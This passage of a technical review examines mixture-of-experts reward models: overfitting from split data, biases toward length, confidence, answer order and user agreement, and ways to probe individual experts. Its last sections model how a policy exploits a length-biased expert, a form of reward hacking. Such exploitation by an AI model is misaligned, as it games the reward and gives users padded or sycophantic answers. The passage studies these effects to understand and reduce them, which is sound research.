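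Most of the direct evidence on overfitting comes from token-routed language models. *Switch Transformers* (2021) notes that these models can overfit more severely on small tasks than conventional (dense) models because they have far more parameters for the same amount of computation. The paper proposes reducing this with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. A dropout rate of 0.4 inside the experts and 0.1 elsewhere improved results on four smaller tasks.

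In *ST-MoE*, Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022) tested the idea by comparing a 32-expert model with a dense model that used about the same computation. They fine-tuned both on CommitmentBank, which has 250 training examples, and on ReCoRD, which has more than 100,000. The sparse model fitted the training examples faster on both tasks. On held-out examples, it did worse than the dense model on CommitmentBank but several points better on ReCoRD.

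In a larger comparison, the sparse model did worse than the dense model on only two tasks, CommitmentBank and the Winograd Schema Challenge (259 training examples), which Zoph and colleagues take as further support for overfitting. *On the comparability of Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) lists validation sets of 57 and 104 examples for these tasks, so the drop from 100% to 98.2% on CommitmentBank is only one example, and the drop from 95.2% to 93.3% on the Winograd Schema Challenge is only two. The sparse model did better on COPA, scoring 91% to the dense model's 83%, even though COPA has only 400 training examples. The models in this comparison also trained on a mixture of all the tasks, so no expert had to learn from 250 examples alone.

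Other early papers report similar problems but disagree about the cause. *On the Representation Collapse of Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2022) found that sparse models tended to overfit and route inconsistently during fine-tuning, and that freezing the router and experts helped. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) points to poorly chosen training settings, because the best learning rate and batch size can differ greatly between sparse and dense models. In Zoph and colleagues' tests, sparse models did better with small batches and high learning rates, nearly the opposite of dense models. Fu and Xue trained their dense and mixture models with the same settings, which could have affected their comparison.

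*Sparse Backpropagation for MoE Training* (2023) suggests that a badly trained router may also cause some of the apparent overfitting. In English-German translation, adding experts lowered the training loss but worsened the translations, which looks like overfitting. Improving only the router's training method let the mixtures with two and four experts beat the dense model. The variety of the data also matters. In *Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning* (2023), sparse models sometimes trailed dense ones after fine-tuning on a single task, but they gained more than dense models from instruction tuning and improved more with additional tasks than with additional experts.

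The most systematic study, *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026), trained language models from scratch on a fixed number of tokens but varied how many of those tokens were unique. At 80 million active parameters (those used for each token), dense models could repeat the data about eight times with little damage, while mixtures began to perform worse at four repetitions. The mixtures still beat the dense models at 16 repetitions but had fallen behind by 32. The pattern was much the same for web text, code, scientific papers and encyclopedia articles.

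Jha and colleagues also looked for the mechanism that the divided-data argument predicts by tracking the top-ranked expert for each token. At 10% of the way through training, 60% of these assignments stayed the same between two checkpoints. By the end, more than 95% did. An expert therefore keeps training on the same small portion of the data. Removing a single expert also did more damage in models trained on repeated data. With 128 experts, the damage was 2.3 times as large at 32 repetitions as with unique data, compared with 1.1 times for 16 experts.

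Two of their results suggest that routing is only part of the explanation. A dense model with 200 million parameters reacted to repetition about as strongly as mixtures with 158 million and 244 million parameters in total, which used only 80 million for each token. A mixture may thus overfit more than a dense model that uses the same number of parameters per token, but no more than a dense model with the same total size. Dropout also greatly reduced the overfitting, and the researchers think it didn't work by making the routing more flexible. With strong enough dropout, mixtures beat dense models even at 64 repetitions. Jha and colleagues hypothesize that the overfitting comes mainly from what the experts learn rather than from the router's choices.

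### The size of preference data sets

The reward models discussed so far were trained on thousands or tens of thousands of pairs. The last column below shows how many pairs each expert would receive if the router split them equally, with no overlap.

| Reward model and data | Training pairs | Experts | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Mu and colleagues, Reddit answers | 36,000 | 5 | 7,200 |
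| MiCRo, HelpSteer2 | 23,500 | 5 | 4,700 |
| Fu and Xue, Anthropic helpfulness data | 10,000 | 7 routed, 2 active | 2,900 |
| MiCRo, preference-reversal data | 5,800 | 10 | 580 |
| PrefMoE, robot control | 1,800 | 4 | 450 |

All these shares are larger than CommitmentBank's 250 examples, but some are less than three times as large. Counting pairs can also overstate how much information they contain. Shen and colleagues turned HelpSteer2's ratings for five qualities into separate pairs, so the same two answers can appear up to five times. Each pair also supplies only one binary label, whereas a language model in pretraining learns from every token.

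Fu and Xue trained for three passes over their data, fewer than the four at which Jha and colleagues saw mixtures' performance suffer. That threshold may not apply to reward models, which start from a trained language model and have far less data for their size. Fu and Xue's design also divides the data less than the number of experts suggests. Their equations imply seven routed experts and one shared expert. With six routed experts active at a time, each routed expert would process 6/7 of the tokens, about as much text as 8,600 pairs contain.

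Counting pairs is a poor guide to overfitting in token-routed models. Zoph and colleagues found experts that specialized in punctuation, verbs or proper names. In a reward model, a punctuation expert might process only 3% of the tokens, but these would come from nearly every pair, so it could still learn from almost all the labels. The semicolon example applies directly only when the router sends whole prompts to different experts.

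Fu and Xue's accuracy figures give little sign that the mixture overfits more than the dense model. Before merging, their TinyLlama mixture with two active experts correctly ordered 59.8% of the held-out harmlessness pairs, 53.8% of the helpfulness pairs and 57.0% of the WebGPT pairs. The dense model scored 51.2%, 44.6% and 52.2% on the same pairs. An overfitted mixture should have done badly on them. But the dense model is a weak baseline, since guessing would score 50%. The paper also gives no accuracy on the training pairs, so the gap between training and test accuracy is unknown.

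If dividing the data were the main problem, activating more experts per token should help, because each expert would train on more tokens. Going from two active experts to six raised the unmerged model's accuracy on helpfulness (to 56.2%) and WebGPT (to 60.2%) but lowered it on harmlessness (to 57.4%). With 500 test pairs in each of the two Anthropic sets, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so these differences don't settle whether dividing the data is the main problem.

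### What experts gain from conflicting preferences

The case for splitting the data is that one scoring rule may be wrong for everyone. Shen and colleagues' Theorem 3.2 makes this precise. Suppose that labels come from K groups of people, and that each group supplies at least a share ρ of the labels for every prompt. Any single Bradley-Terry model then has an average loss of at least

2ρK · E[ Var(p̄₁, …, p̄_K) ] + H

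Here p̄_k is the average probability that group k prefers the first of two answers to a prompt, the variance is taken across the groups, E averages over prompts, and H is the uncertainty that remains even if one knows which group supplied each label. The proof splits the loss into H and the average divergence between the groups' true probabilities and the model's single prediction. It then averages over pairs of answers and applies Pinsker's inequality, which bounds each divergence from below by twice the squared difference in probability. The variance appears because the average squared difference between a single prediction and the K groups' probabilities is at least the variance of those probabilities.

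The averaging step makes the stated bound weaker than it needs to be. If both answers come independently from the same language model, as the paper assumes, each group prefers the first answer half the time on average. All the p̄_k are then 0.5 and the variance term vanishes. The rest of the proof still works without that step, and it gives the same bound with the variance computed for each pair of answers. This version does support the conclusion. For example, if two equally large groups prefer an answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the best single prediction is 0.5, with a loss of 0.69. Knowing the group would reduce the loss to 0.33. The actual gap is 0.37, and the corrected lower bound is 0.32.

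However, the theorem doesn't show that a mixture does better. The proof relies only on the model making one prediction per pair without knowing the group, which is also true of a mixture's combined probability. In the example, a mixture with one perfect expert per group and equal weights also predicts 0.5. The mixture can do better only if the input reveals which group's preferences apply.

Shen and colleagues provide that information by adding the relevant criterion to the prompt before they retrain the router on a few examples. On the preference-reversal data, where the labels conflict by design, the mixture then reached 82.2%, compared with 65.9% for a single head without this extra supervision. The gap was much smaller when they trained the heads on a general collection of 700,000 pairs, with the mixture at 81.1% and the single head at 80.0%.

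Adding heads did little harm in these experiments. The accuracy of the best heads stayed stable as K grew, and redundant heads tended to get low weights, although retraining the router took more examples with more heads. One reason may be that each head is a linear function of a frozen network's features and can't learn new ones. This limits memorization only if there are many more pairs than features, because a linear head can fit any set of labels if the pairs' feature differences are linearly independent. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3,000 features, so a head that learned from 580 pairs could in principle memorize them all. Soft routing and short training make this less likely.

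*PrefMoE* claims that experts make preference learning more robust, the opposite of Fu and Xue's claim. Its reward model first processes a robot's movements and surroundings with shared encoders. Four experts then combine these two streams in different ways, and a router weights the resulting scores. The labels come from 100 people for simulated walking and maze tasks and from 10 people for manipulation tasks. With a single expert, the model is identical to an earlier system, PrefMMT, so comparing the two isolates the effect of adding experts. The table shows the average scores of policies trained on each reward.

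| | One expert (PrefMMT) | Four experts (PrefMoE) |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 77.4 | 84.3 |
| Maze navigation | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Manipulation success | 73.4% | 74.6% |

The advantage was negligible when 10 people labeled the locomotion pairs and grew as the number of annotators rose to 100, with the total number of pairs unchanged. On a door-opening task, where the paper suggests that annotators mostly agreed, the single expert did better (80.8% against 74.7%). These results are consistent with experts helping when people disagree. But the router isn't given the annotator's identity, so it can't separate annotators who judge the same pair differently.

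Part of the four-expert model's benefit may come from averaging its experts, or simply from having more parameters, rather than from learning group preferences. When the researchers randomly flipped an additional 30% of the labels, the four-expert model kept 88% of its locomotion score and the single expert kept 74%, which widened the lead from about 7 points to 17. Random flips contain no group preferences for experts to learn. The paper can't rule out this explanation because it doesn't test a single model of equal size. Its text and table also disagree in places, for instance on which model performed best in the medium-sized maze.

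PrefMoE's good results are more surprising because it trains for up to 10,000 passes over about 1,800 pairs. The researchers keep the version with the lowest validation loss, which probably prevents much of the overfitting. They report that without the balancing term, a single expert dominated within 1,000 passes. That differs from the nearly uniform routing in Wang, Mu and colleagues' plain mixtures, perhaps because PrefMoE's experts are whole encoders that train together with the rest of the network.

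### When splitting costs more than it gains

A simple calculation shows how the two effects compare. Suppose that a feature agrees with the label at one rate in a region with m pairs and at a different rate across all n pairs. The regional estimate is noisier, with a variance of about 0.25/m instead of 0.25/n, while the overall estimate is biased for that region. Splitting reduces the expected squared error only if

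(regional rate − overall rate)² > 0.25/m − 0.25/n

With n = 10,000 and a single feature, the rates have to differ by more than 1.3 percentage points in a region of 1,250 pairs, 2.8 points in a region of 300, and 9.1 points in a region of 30. If an expert estimates 100 features from 300 pairs and only one of them behaves differently in its region, the rates for that feature have to differ by about 28 points to make up for the extra noise in the others.

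Splitting the data among experts is therefore most likely to do more harm than good when the router sends an expert a small, fixed set of prompts on which people judge answers much as they do on other prompts. Large trainable experts and many passes over the data increase the overfitting. A shared expert can reduce it by learning the common features from all the pairs, so that the other experts only have to learn how judgments differ on their own prompts.

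By this criterion, splitting is worthwhile in the length example. With 1,000 pairs in the advice region and 100 features, of which only length behaves differently, the threshold is 15 points. The actual difference is almost 28. The specialized expert predicts people's choices better than the single rule does because it gives longer answers a much larger bonus.

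## Do reward experts learn length, templates and other surface features?

The advice expert at the end of the last section, which learned a large bonus for long answers, was an invented example. Fu and Xue suspect that real experts learn similar biases, but they don't inspect any. Conventional reward models have some of the same biases without routing, so routing can't have caused them there. The closest examination of individual experts found some that seem to favour long, generic answers and others that seem to favour short ones, but it didn't measure how many points any of them gives for length alone.

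### Length in conventional reward models

*A Long Way to Go* by Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2024) is an early study of reward models that score long answers highly whether or not they are helpful. Developers have since curated their training data to remove this preference. *One Bias After Another* by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examines five reward models to find out what remained of it. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one is from the research institute AllenAI, and the oldest is from the OpenAssistant project, built on the DeBERTa language model. All but the last were close to the state of the art.

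The length test uses grade-school maths problems, because a solution can grow longer without becoming more correct. Fein and colleagues had a language model solve each problem 100 times, checked the answers, and picked one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same language model then rewrote the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model unaffected by length should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether it sees the original or the longer version. The last two columns of the table show how scores correlate with length on two other sets of prompts.

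| Reward model | Correct solution preferred, short version | Correct solution preferred, long version | Score and length, across prompts | Score and length, within one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.611 | 0.168 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.465 | 0.088 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.296 | 0.065 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.369 | −0.061 |
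| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.267 | 0.134 |

The DeBERTa model shows the classic bias toward longer answers. It did no better than chance when the two solutions were about equally long, but it usually picked the correct solution when that solution was much longer. The four newer models did the opposite, often scoring a wrong solution above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues call this overcorrection. However, a small language model (8 billion parameters) wrote the long versions and may have explained things badly, which could account for some of the drop in accuracy.

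On RewardBench 2, a benchmark with varied prompts, all five models tended to give longer answers higher scores. This correlation may partly reflect prompts that attract answers that are both longer and better. Among 64 answers to the same general request, the correlation was much weaker, and slightly negative for the AllenAI model. Skywork-Llama-8B lost accuracy when a correct maths solution became longer, yet it gave slightly higher scores to longer answers to general requests. Quality may vary with length among those answers, so the two results don't measure quite the same thing. They do suggest that a conventional model, which has no router, can treat length differently for different kinds of prompts.

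Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias from the finished models. Their correction works on the final internal state, a list of numbers h from which the last layer computes the score. They average h over the long correct solutions, subtract the average over the short ones, and rescale the result to a vector p of size 1. This vector is the direction that separates long solutions from short ones. The correction replaces h with

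h − (p · h) p

If the last layer computes the score as w · h, removing the length direction p subtracts (p · h)(w · p) from it, where p · h is how far the answer lies along that direction and w · p is how strongly the model rewards or penalizes it.

On the maths problems, the correction reduced the gap between the two versions from 34 points to 1 for the DeBERTa model and from 25 to 6 for the AllenAI model, but only from 7.5 to 5.5 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. In another test, where each reward model picked the best of 64 maths solutions, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8% with a newly fitted direction, and all of the gain came from the DeBERTa model.

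### Confidence, order, agreement and style

The same five models penalized answers that admit uncertainty. When Fein and colleagues added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer, the models preferred that answer to a confident wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often on average. The penalty ranged from 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. Removing the direction for uncertainty changed the penalty to between −3.6 and 1.8 points.

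That direction can also contain useful information. In a related test, the researchers labelled answers with low, medium or high confidence and checked whether the models favoured high confidence mainly on questions they could answer. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correction raised the correlation between favoured confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, although a half-strength correction did no harm.

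The order of the options also affected accuracy. Fein and colleagues put the correct option in each of the four positions in multiple-choice questions and measured accuracy for each position. The standard deviation across positions was 27.7 points for the DeBERTa model on maths questions but 0.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B on general-knowledge questions. The correction reduced the DeBERTa figure to 4.3 but often made little difference to the newer models.

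The sycophancy test, which measured undue agreement with the user, added a suggested answer to each question. It used only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion, so agreeing with a wrong suggestion was clearly a mistake. The models still favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) to 63% (DeBERTa) of cases. Removing a single direction didn't solve this problem. For the AllenAI model on maths questions, it raised agreement with wrong suggestions from 76% to 89%. On questions that this model had got wrong without a suggestion, it cut agreement with correct suggestions from 96% to 28%.

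The last bias concerns the style of particular language models, which is the closest any of these tests comes to templates. For 4,800 answers, Fein and colleagues calculated how probable each text was under one language model compared with the median of nine others. They correlated this relative probability with the reward, and did the same for each of the ten models. The average size of the correlations was only about 0.1, but all five reward models tended to give higher scores to answers that were relatively probable under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

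Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models learn to recognize the style of the language models that wrote their training data. This can't explain the DeBERTa model's correlation of 0.18, because OpenAssistant released that model in 2023, before Qwen2.5 existed. The measure probably also reflects quality, or habits that many language models share.

### Finding out what an expert favours

Wang, Mu and colleagues' experts are linear heads on a frozen reward model, so they can use any feature that the model's final internal state represents along a single direction. Length is such a feature in the models that Fein and colleagues tested. In the four newer models, a linear classifier given one long and one short solution ranked the long one higher at least 99.6% of the time. One expert in a mixture could therefore learn to reward length while another learned to penalize it.

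Routing weights can't reveal whether this has happened, because they show only an expert's topics, such as the competition maths problems that one expert received in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*. *Beyond Routing Weights*, by the same group, therefore ranks pairs by contribution contrast, the expert's routing weight times its margin. A positive value means that the expert supports the preferred answer. The absolute value shows how strongly the expert separates the two answers in the final score. For example, suppose that someone asks how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth, and that people prefer a short, correct answer to a long, rambling one. With three invented experts, the calculation might look like this:

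| | Routing weight | Margin for the short answer | Contribution contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.6 | +0.2 | +0.12 |
| Expert B | 0.3 | −1.5 | −0.45 |
| Expert C | 0.1 | +2.0 | +0.20 |
| Whole model | | | −0.13 |

The model wrongly scores the rambling answer higher because of expert B, although expert A has the largest weight and expert C the largest margin. Without expert B, the total would be +0.32 and the short answer would win. If only expert A or only expert C were removed, the rambling answer would still win. Rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 wouldn't change which answer wins in any of these cases, because it multiplies the total by a positive number.

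Wang, Mu and colleagues applied this method to 20-expert models that they trained separately on the 700,000-pair collection (700K) and the Reddit data. For each expert, they selected the ten validation pairs with the largest absolute contribution contrasts. They showed GPT-5 the prompts and both answers, marked the answer that received the expert's larger contribution, and asked for one short description of the common pattern.

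### Twenty experts on two data sets

Three of the 20 experts on 700K fit Fu and Xue's suspicion well. One favoured "Lengthy, conversational elaborations" over concise, direct answers, another favoured generic, textbook-style exposition, and a third favoured broad, tangential exposition over following the instructions. Some experts favoured answers that resemble templates. One favoured a numbered plan followed by Python code for competitive-programming tasks, and another favoured step-by-step calculations with a boxed final answer for maths word problems. Three experts shared the same description, exact adherence to output-format constraints. Most of the others favoured detailed, structured or concrete answers, and one favoured correcting false premises.

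The Reddit experts differed more in the answers they favoured. Three preferred concise recommendations, tips or authoritative answers. Three others preferred detail or personal experience to brief replies, one-line suggestions or terse explanations. One expert favoured blunt, sardonic humour over polite replies, and one favoured references and links to authoritative sources in cooking questions. Opposite preferences could partly cancel out in an average over the whole data set, so a mixture with little overall length bias might still contain experts that respond strongly to length.

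Some of these preferences are reasonable. If a prompt asks for a table with two columns, an expert should reward an answer that has one. A boxed final answer may be a convention that makes maths solutions easier to check. Such a preference becomes a surface bias when the expert rewards a format nobody asked for, or rewards a wrong solution because its result is boxed. The descriptions don't distinguish reasonable preferences from surface biases.

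The descriptions are also rough summaries. To test them, Wang, Mu and colleagues had a smaller version of GPT-5 judge which answer in a held-out pair better matched an expert's description, then compared these judgments with the expert's contributions. The average correlation was 0.357 on 700K and 0.421 on Reddit. This was better than the other methods they tested, but it leaves most of the variation in the experts' contributions unexplained. Human judges who saw some of the Reddit experts' top pairs rated the pairs as more coherent and the descriptions as better than those from the other methods.

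The prompt's wording may have influenced the results. It asked GPT-5 for a single pattern and gave several sample descriptions. One sample, "follows exact output-format constraints", nearly matches the description GPT-5 gave three experts on 700K. Another, about concise recommendations instead of extended explanations, closely resembles one Reddit expert's description. The researchers may have written the samples after seeing similar patterns in the data, or GPT-5 may have reused phrases from its instructions.

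The experts' accuracy helps explain where the preference for long answers came from. On 700K, experts ordered 94.4% of their top-ranked pairs correctly, averaged over all experts and five training runs. If the model whose expert descriptions were published was typical, the three experts that favoured lengthy, generic or tangential answers must have averaged at least 63%, because the other 17 can't have exceeded 100%. So these three experts, on average, matched the labels on most of their top-ranked pairs. Either the labels favoured such answers, or the longer answers in these pairs were better in other ways.

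### Does removing an expert change the verdict?

An expert's peculiar preference matters less if the model would prefer the same answer without that expert. To test this, Wang, Mu and colleagues ranked the pairs by contribution contrast for each expert, removed that expert, and counted how often the preferred answer changed among the top 1% to 10% of pairs. On average, it changed in 1.29% of these cases on 700K and 7.23% on Reddit.

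The rate on 700K is low because the other experts were nearly as accurate as the expert in question on the same pairs (1.68 points lower on average), so they usually supported the same answer. They may still have relied on different features. If one expert scores an answer highly for its length and the others score it highly for its content, removing the first won't reveal the difference.

The test also probably misses many pairs where an expert decides the verdict. A large contribution often comes with a large total margin, which is hard to reverse. An expert has more influence when the others nearly balance, even if its own contribution is small. On the Reddit data, slightly more verdicts changed when pairs were ranked by routing weight (8.29%) than when the same model's pairs were ranked by contribution contrast (7.94%). Wang, Mu and colleagues report no rates for pairs outside the top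 10%, which may include many close ones.

The main advantage of contribution contrast was that it selected pairs on which experts agreed with the whole model more often, 93.44% of the time compared with 77.86% for pairs selected by routing weights. Part of this difference is automatic, because an expert with a large contribution pulls the total towards its own side.

The effect of removing an expert also varied erratically with the number of experts. On Reddit, removal changed 6.63% of verdicts with five experts, 0.06% with ten, 7.94% with 20, 0.50% with 30 and 3.09% with 50. A figure of about 7% therefore applies to particular models and is a poor guide to other mixtures. The rate with 20 experts was similar, at 7.86%, when a different frozen reward model was used.

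### How the training objective shapes the experts

These experts result partly from the extra terms in the training objective. Wang, Mu and colleagues used the same three kinds of terms as before, for sparsity, balance and diversity, but applied them to the sizes of the contributions instead of the routing weights. The table shows the effect of changing these terms on the Reddit data. Advantage is an expert's accuracy on its top-ranked pairs minus the other experts' average accuracy, in percentage points.

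| Training objective | Model accuracy | Expert agrees with model | Verdict changes after removal | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra terms | 70.85% | 99.79% | 0.02% | 0.11 |
| All three terms | 70.74% | 93.44% | 7.94% | 6.21 |
| No sparsity term | 71.06% | 85.80% | 7.02% | 12.56 |
| Sparsity term doubled | 70.05% | 62.26% | 0.03% | 2.81 |
| No balance term | 70.68% | 57.78% | 0.00% | 4.18 |
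| No diversity term | 70.92% | 94.32% | 2.40% | 5.13 |

Without extra terms, the experts were near-duplicates, as in the group's earlier experiments. Each agreed with the whole model almost all the time, and removing one rarely mattered. If such a model has a length bias, all its experts probably share it, so the router can do little to strengthen or weaken it.

Wang, Mu and colleagues conclude that the sparsity term encourages the model to rely on a single dominant expert and that the balance term counteracts this. The rows with a doubled sparsity term and without a balance term fit that account. If one expert determines nearly every verdict, the other 19 may agree with the model only slightly more often than chance, and removing any of them changes nothing. But removing the dominant expert should change some verdicts. If it changed the verdicts on even 10% of that expert's top-ranked pairs,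 the average over all 20 experts would be 0.5%, not 0.00%. Perhaps the remaining experts agreed on those pairs, which are likely to be clear-cut. None of the published variants uses the sparsity term alone.

An expert can dominate in this sense without a large routing weight. In the version with the extra terms on the routing weights, experts agreed with the whole model on only 57.61% of the pairs for which they received the most weight, and removing them changed 1.28% of the model's verdicts on those pairs. For many prompts, the expert with the most weight evidently didn't determine the outcome, so checking the router's balance wouldn't reveal this kind of dominance. Neither would checking the model's accuracy, which stayed between 70% and 71% in all the rows above.

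### Measuring an expert's response to length

None of these experiments measures how an expert's score depends on length. An expert that seems to favour lengthy elaborations may instead be responding to a conversational tone, or to useful detail that takes more words. Wang, Mu and colleagues also didn't train a policy on these models, so it isn't known whether a policy would learn to write the elaborations.

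A direct measurement would use several answers to each prompt and fit a regression for each expert:

r_k(x, y) = a_x + b_k · length(y) + c_k · quality(y) + error

a_x is a separate constant for each prompt, so differences between easy and hard prompts don't affect the result. The slope b_k is how many points expert k gives for additional length when quality stays the same. Leaving out quality would give the wrong slope if longer answers also tend to be better. For example, suppose an expert gives one point per unit of quality and nothing for length, and every additional 100 words come with 0.3 more units of quality. A regression on length alone would then show a bonus of 0.3 points per 100 words, even though the expert has no length bias.

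Wang, Xiong and colleagues came close to this measurement with ArmoRM. They found that most of its 19 heads correlated strongly with the one that predicts verbosity. Since routing weights can't be negative, the final score would have the same bias. So before training the router, they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from every other score, chosen to make the correlation between the two zero on a reference data set. They used a rank correlation; with Pearson correlation, the multiple would have been exactly the slope of a regression on verbosity.

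But their adjustment doesn't hold quality fixed, and it uses a predicted verbosity rating instead of a word count. It also removes only the overall correlation, which can hide biases within individual prompts. Fein and colleagues observed this with an existing length correction. The correction reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across prompts, but slightly increased it within prompts, from 0.103 to 0.116.

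Researchers can most easily hold quality fixed when answers are verifiably right or wrong. They could use Fein and colleagues' maths solutions if they also checked the long versions for errors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) instead measures the correlation between length and score on the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, which deliberately confounds surface cues with quality. Researchers could measure the same correlation for each expert's score rather than the whole model's. For advice or creative writing, people would need to rate quality separately from length, and any error in their ratings would distort the estimated effect of length on score.

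The regression can include other surface features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold markers and how many of an answer's words already appear in the question. To cover templates, the regression needs additional features, such as whether the answer opens with a stock phrase or ends with a boxed result. Length and formatting are often correlated, so the answers would have to vary each separately.

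When the experts are linear and share a frozen network, screening them for length bias may take less computation. Fein and colleagues' direction p needs to be found only once, and its product with each expert's parameters measures how that expert responds to it. A large positive value would mark an expert for closer inspection. This screening can't replace the regression, because p may also capture other differences between the long and short solutions.

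The slope should be measured on the kind of prompts for which the expert has a high routing weight, since its output on other prompts hardly affects the model's score. To tell whether routing has made the bias worse, researchers would also need to measure the same slope for a single-head model with the same frozen network and training pairs.

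## How could a policy exploit a biased expert, and when does routing amplify the bias?

If an expert gives extra points for length, a policy can raise its reward by writing longer answers. The increase in length depends on the size of the bonus, the expert's routing weight and the strength of the KL penalty. Fu and Xue argue that a router amplifies the bias when it "repeatedly selects" such an expert for particular inputs. In an earlier version of their paper, they wrote that a policy often exploits this, but in the latest version they say only that it can.

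A simple model of policy training supports the weaker wording. In this model, concentrating the routing weight puts all the extra length in the answers to a few prompts, without making answers longer on average. The problem can become much worse if the policy's answers affect the routing.

### How far a length bonus moves the policy

Let z be an answer's length, measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average. Suppose that z has a standard normal distribution under the starting model and is independent of quality. One expert, with routing weight w, adds a·z points to its score, and the other experts ignore length. The optimal policy multiplies the starting probabilities by e^(r/β), so its distribution of z is proportional to

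e^(−z²/2) · e^(w·a·z/β)

Completing the square shows that this is a normal distribution with the same spread and a mean of wa/β. Training therefore makes answers longer by wa/β standard deviations on average. The KL divergence due to length is (wa/β)²/2.

Suppose a = 0.4 and β = 0.1. With full weight on the biased expert, the shift is 4 standard deviations and the KL divergence is 8. Only about 3 in 100,000 of the starting model's answers are at least that long. With a weight of 1/8, the shift is 0.5 standard deviations and the KL divergence is 0.125. The bonus is hard to notice at this weight. Given two equally good answers that differ in length by one standard deviation, the reward model would give the longer one a 51% chance of winning, compared with 60% at full weight.

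Published training runs often use penalties weaker than 0.1. Fu and Xue set β to 0.01, and *RLBFF* (2025), a paper on training reward models with yes-or-no criteria, tried 0.01 and 0.05. These values aren't directly comparable, because doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving β. With a = 0.4 and β = 0.01, the formula gives a shift of 40 standard deviations at full weight. No policy would get that far, so the number of training steps or the maximum answer length, rather than the penalty, would limit the shift.

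The same reasoning applies to features other than length. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that, for any bounded measure g of a behaviour, the optimal policy changes its average on a given prompt by

Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / E[e^(r/β)]

The covariance and the average E are both over the starting model's answers. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) A behaviour becomes more common if it is overrepresented among high-scoring answers, whatever the reason for their scores. When optimization is weak, the change is approximately Cov(g, r)/β. In a prompt-gated model, this covariance is the sum of each expert's own covariance with the behaviour, multiplied by that expert's routing weight.

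Shapira and colleagues also tested the theory on sycophancy. They found that the difference in reward between agreeing with a user's false belief and correcting it predicted the direction the policy's behaviour changed. Their theory takes the reward as given, so it applies to mixtures as well as to conventional models, but it doesn't show that mixtures have larger biases.

### Spreading a bias or concentrating it

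The table covers a case with eight experts, one of which has the length bias, and eight equally common kinds of prompts. It compares a router that always gives every expert a weight of 1/8 with one that gives the biased expert full weight on one kind of prompt and none on the others. The figures follow from the model above, with a = 0.4 and β = 0.1.

| | Weight of 1/8 on every prompt | Full weight on one prompt in eight |
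|---|---|---|
| Average length shift | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average squared shift | 0.25 | 2 |
| Average KL divergence from length | 0.125 | 1 |
| Average gain in proxy reward from length | 0.025 | 0.2 |
| Answers more than 2 standard deviations above the old average | 6.7% | 14.2% |
| Answers more than 0.5 standard deviations above the old average | 50.0% | 39.5% |

The average shift is the same because it depends only on the average routing weight. The average squared shift is

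(a/β)² · [(average w)² + variance of w]

Concentration adds the variance of the routing weight across prompts, which makes both the squared shift and the gain in proxy reward from length eight times as large in this example. If the gold reward ignores length, concentration widens the gap between the two rewards even though the average answer length does not increase.

Whether users are worse off depends on how harm increases with length. If every extra word is equally annoying, the two routers cause the same total harm. Concentrating the extra length in one kind of prompt more than doubles the share of answers that are too long if people tolerate answers up to 2 standard deviations above the old average, but reduces that share if they object at 0.5. At the lower threshold, nearly all the answers to that kind of prompt are too long, but the other seven kinds are unaffected.

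Concentration can also change the average shift if the expert's bias varies in size between prompts. Suppose the expert's bonus averages 0.4 points per standard deviation across all prompts but is 0.6 on the prompts where the expert gets full weight. The average shift is then 0.75 with concentration and 0.5 with equal weights. If the bonus on those prompts is instead 0.2, concentration lowers the average shift to 0.25. The advice expert from the earlier example, with its large length bonus, resembles the first case.

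Spreading the weight doesn't help if all the experts have the same bias. If every expert adds a bonus of 0.4, the weighted sum contains the full bonus whatever the router does, and the shift is 4. Similarly, Fu and Xue acknowledge that a combination of several reward models remains vulnerable if the models share biases.

Equal weights help most when the biases have opposite signs. If half the experts add 0.4 points per standard deviation of length and the other half subtract 0.4, equal weights cancel the bias. Concentrating the weights instead lengthens answers by 4 standard deviations on some prompts and shortens them by 4 on others. The Reddit experts in the previous section could be a mild example, since some seemed to favour detail and others brevity.

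If the router rarely uses a biased expert, that expert does less harm under concentrated routing than under equal weights. For example, if it has full weight on one prompt in 100 and none elsewhere, the average shift is 0.04 and the average squared shift is 0.16, both lower than with equal weights. The average squared shifts are equal when the biased expert handles one prompt in 64. Predicting whether routing will amplify the bias therefore requires knowing how often the router sends prompts to the biased expert.

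### Rare faults and competition with quality

The equal average shifts in the table depend on the normal distribution and on a bonus that grows steadily with length. They don't hold for a fault that appears only in rare answers. Shapira and colleagues show that a few very high rewards can make a behaviour more common even if the reward model scores it lower on average, because the factor e^(r/β) grows exponentially with the reward r.

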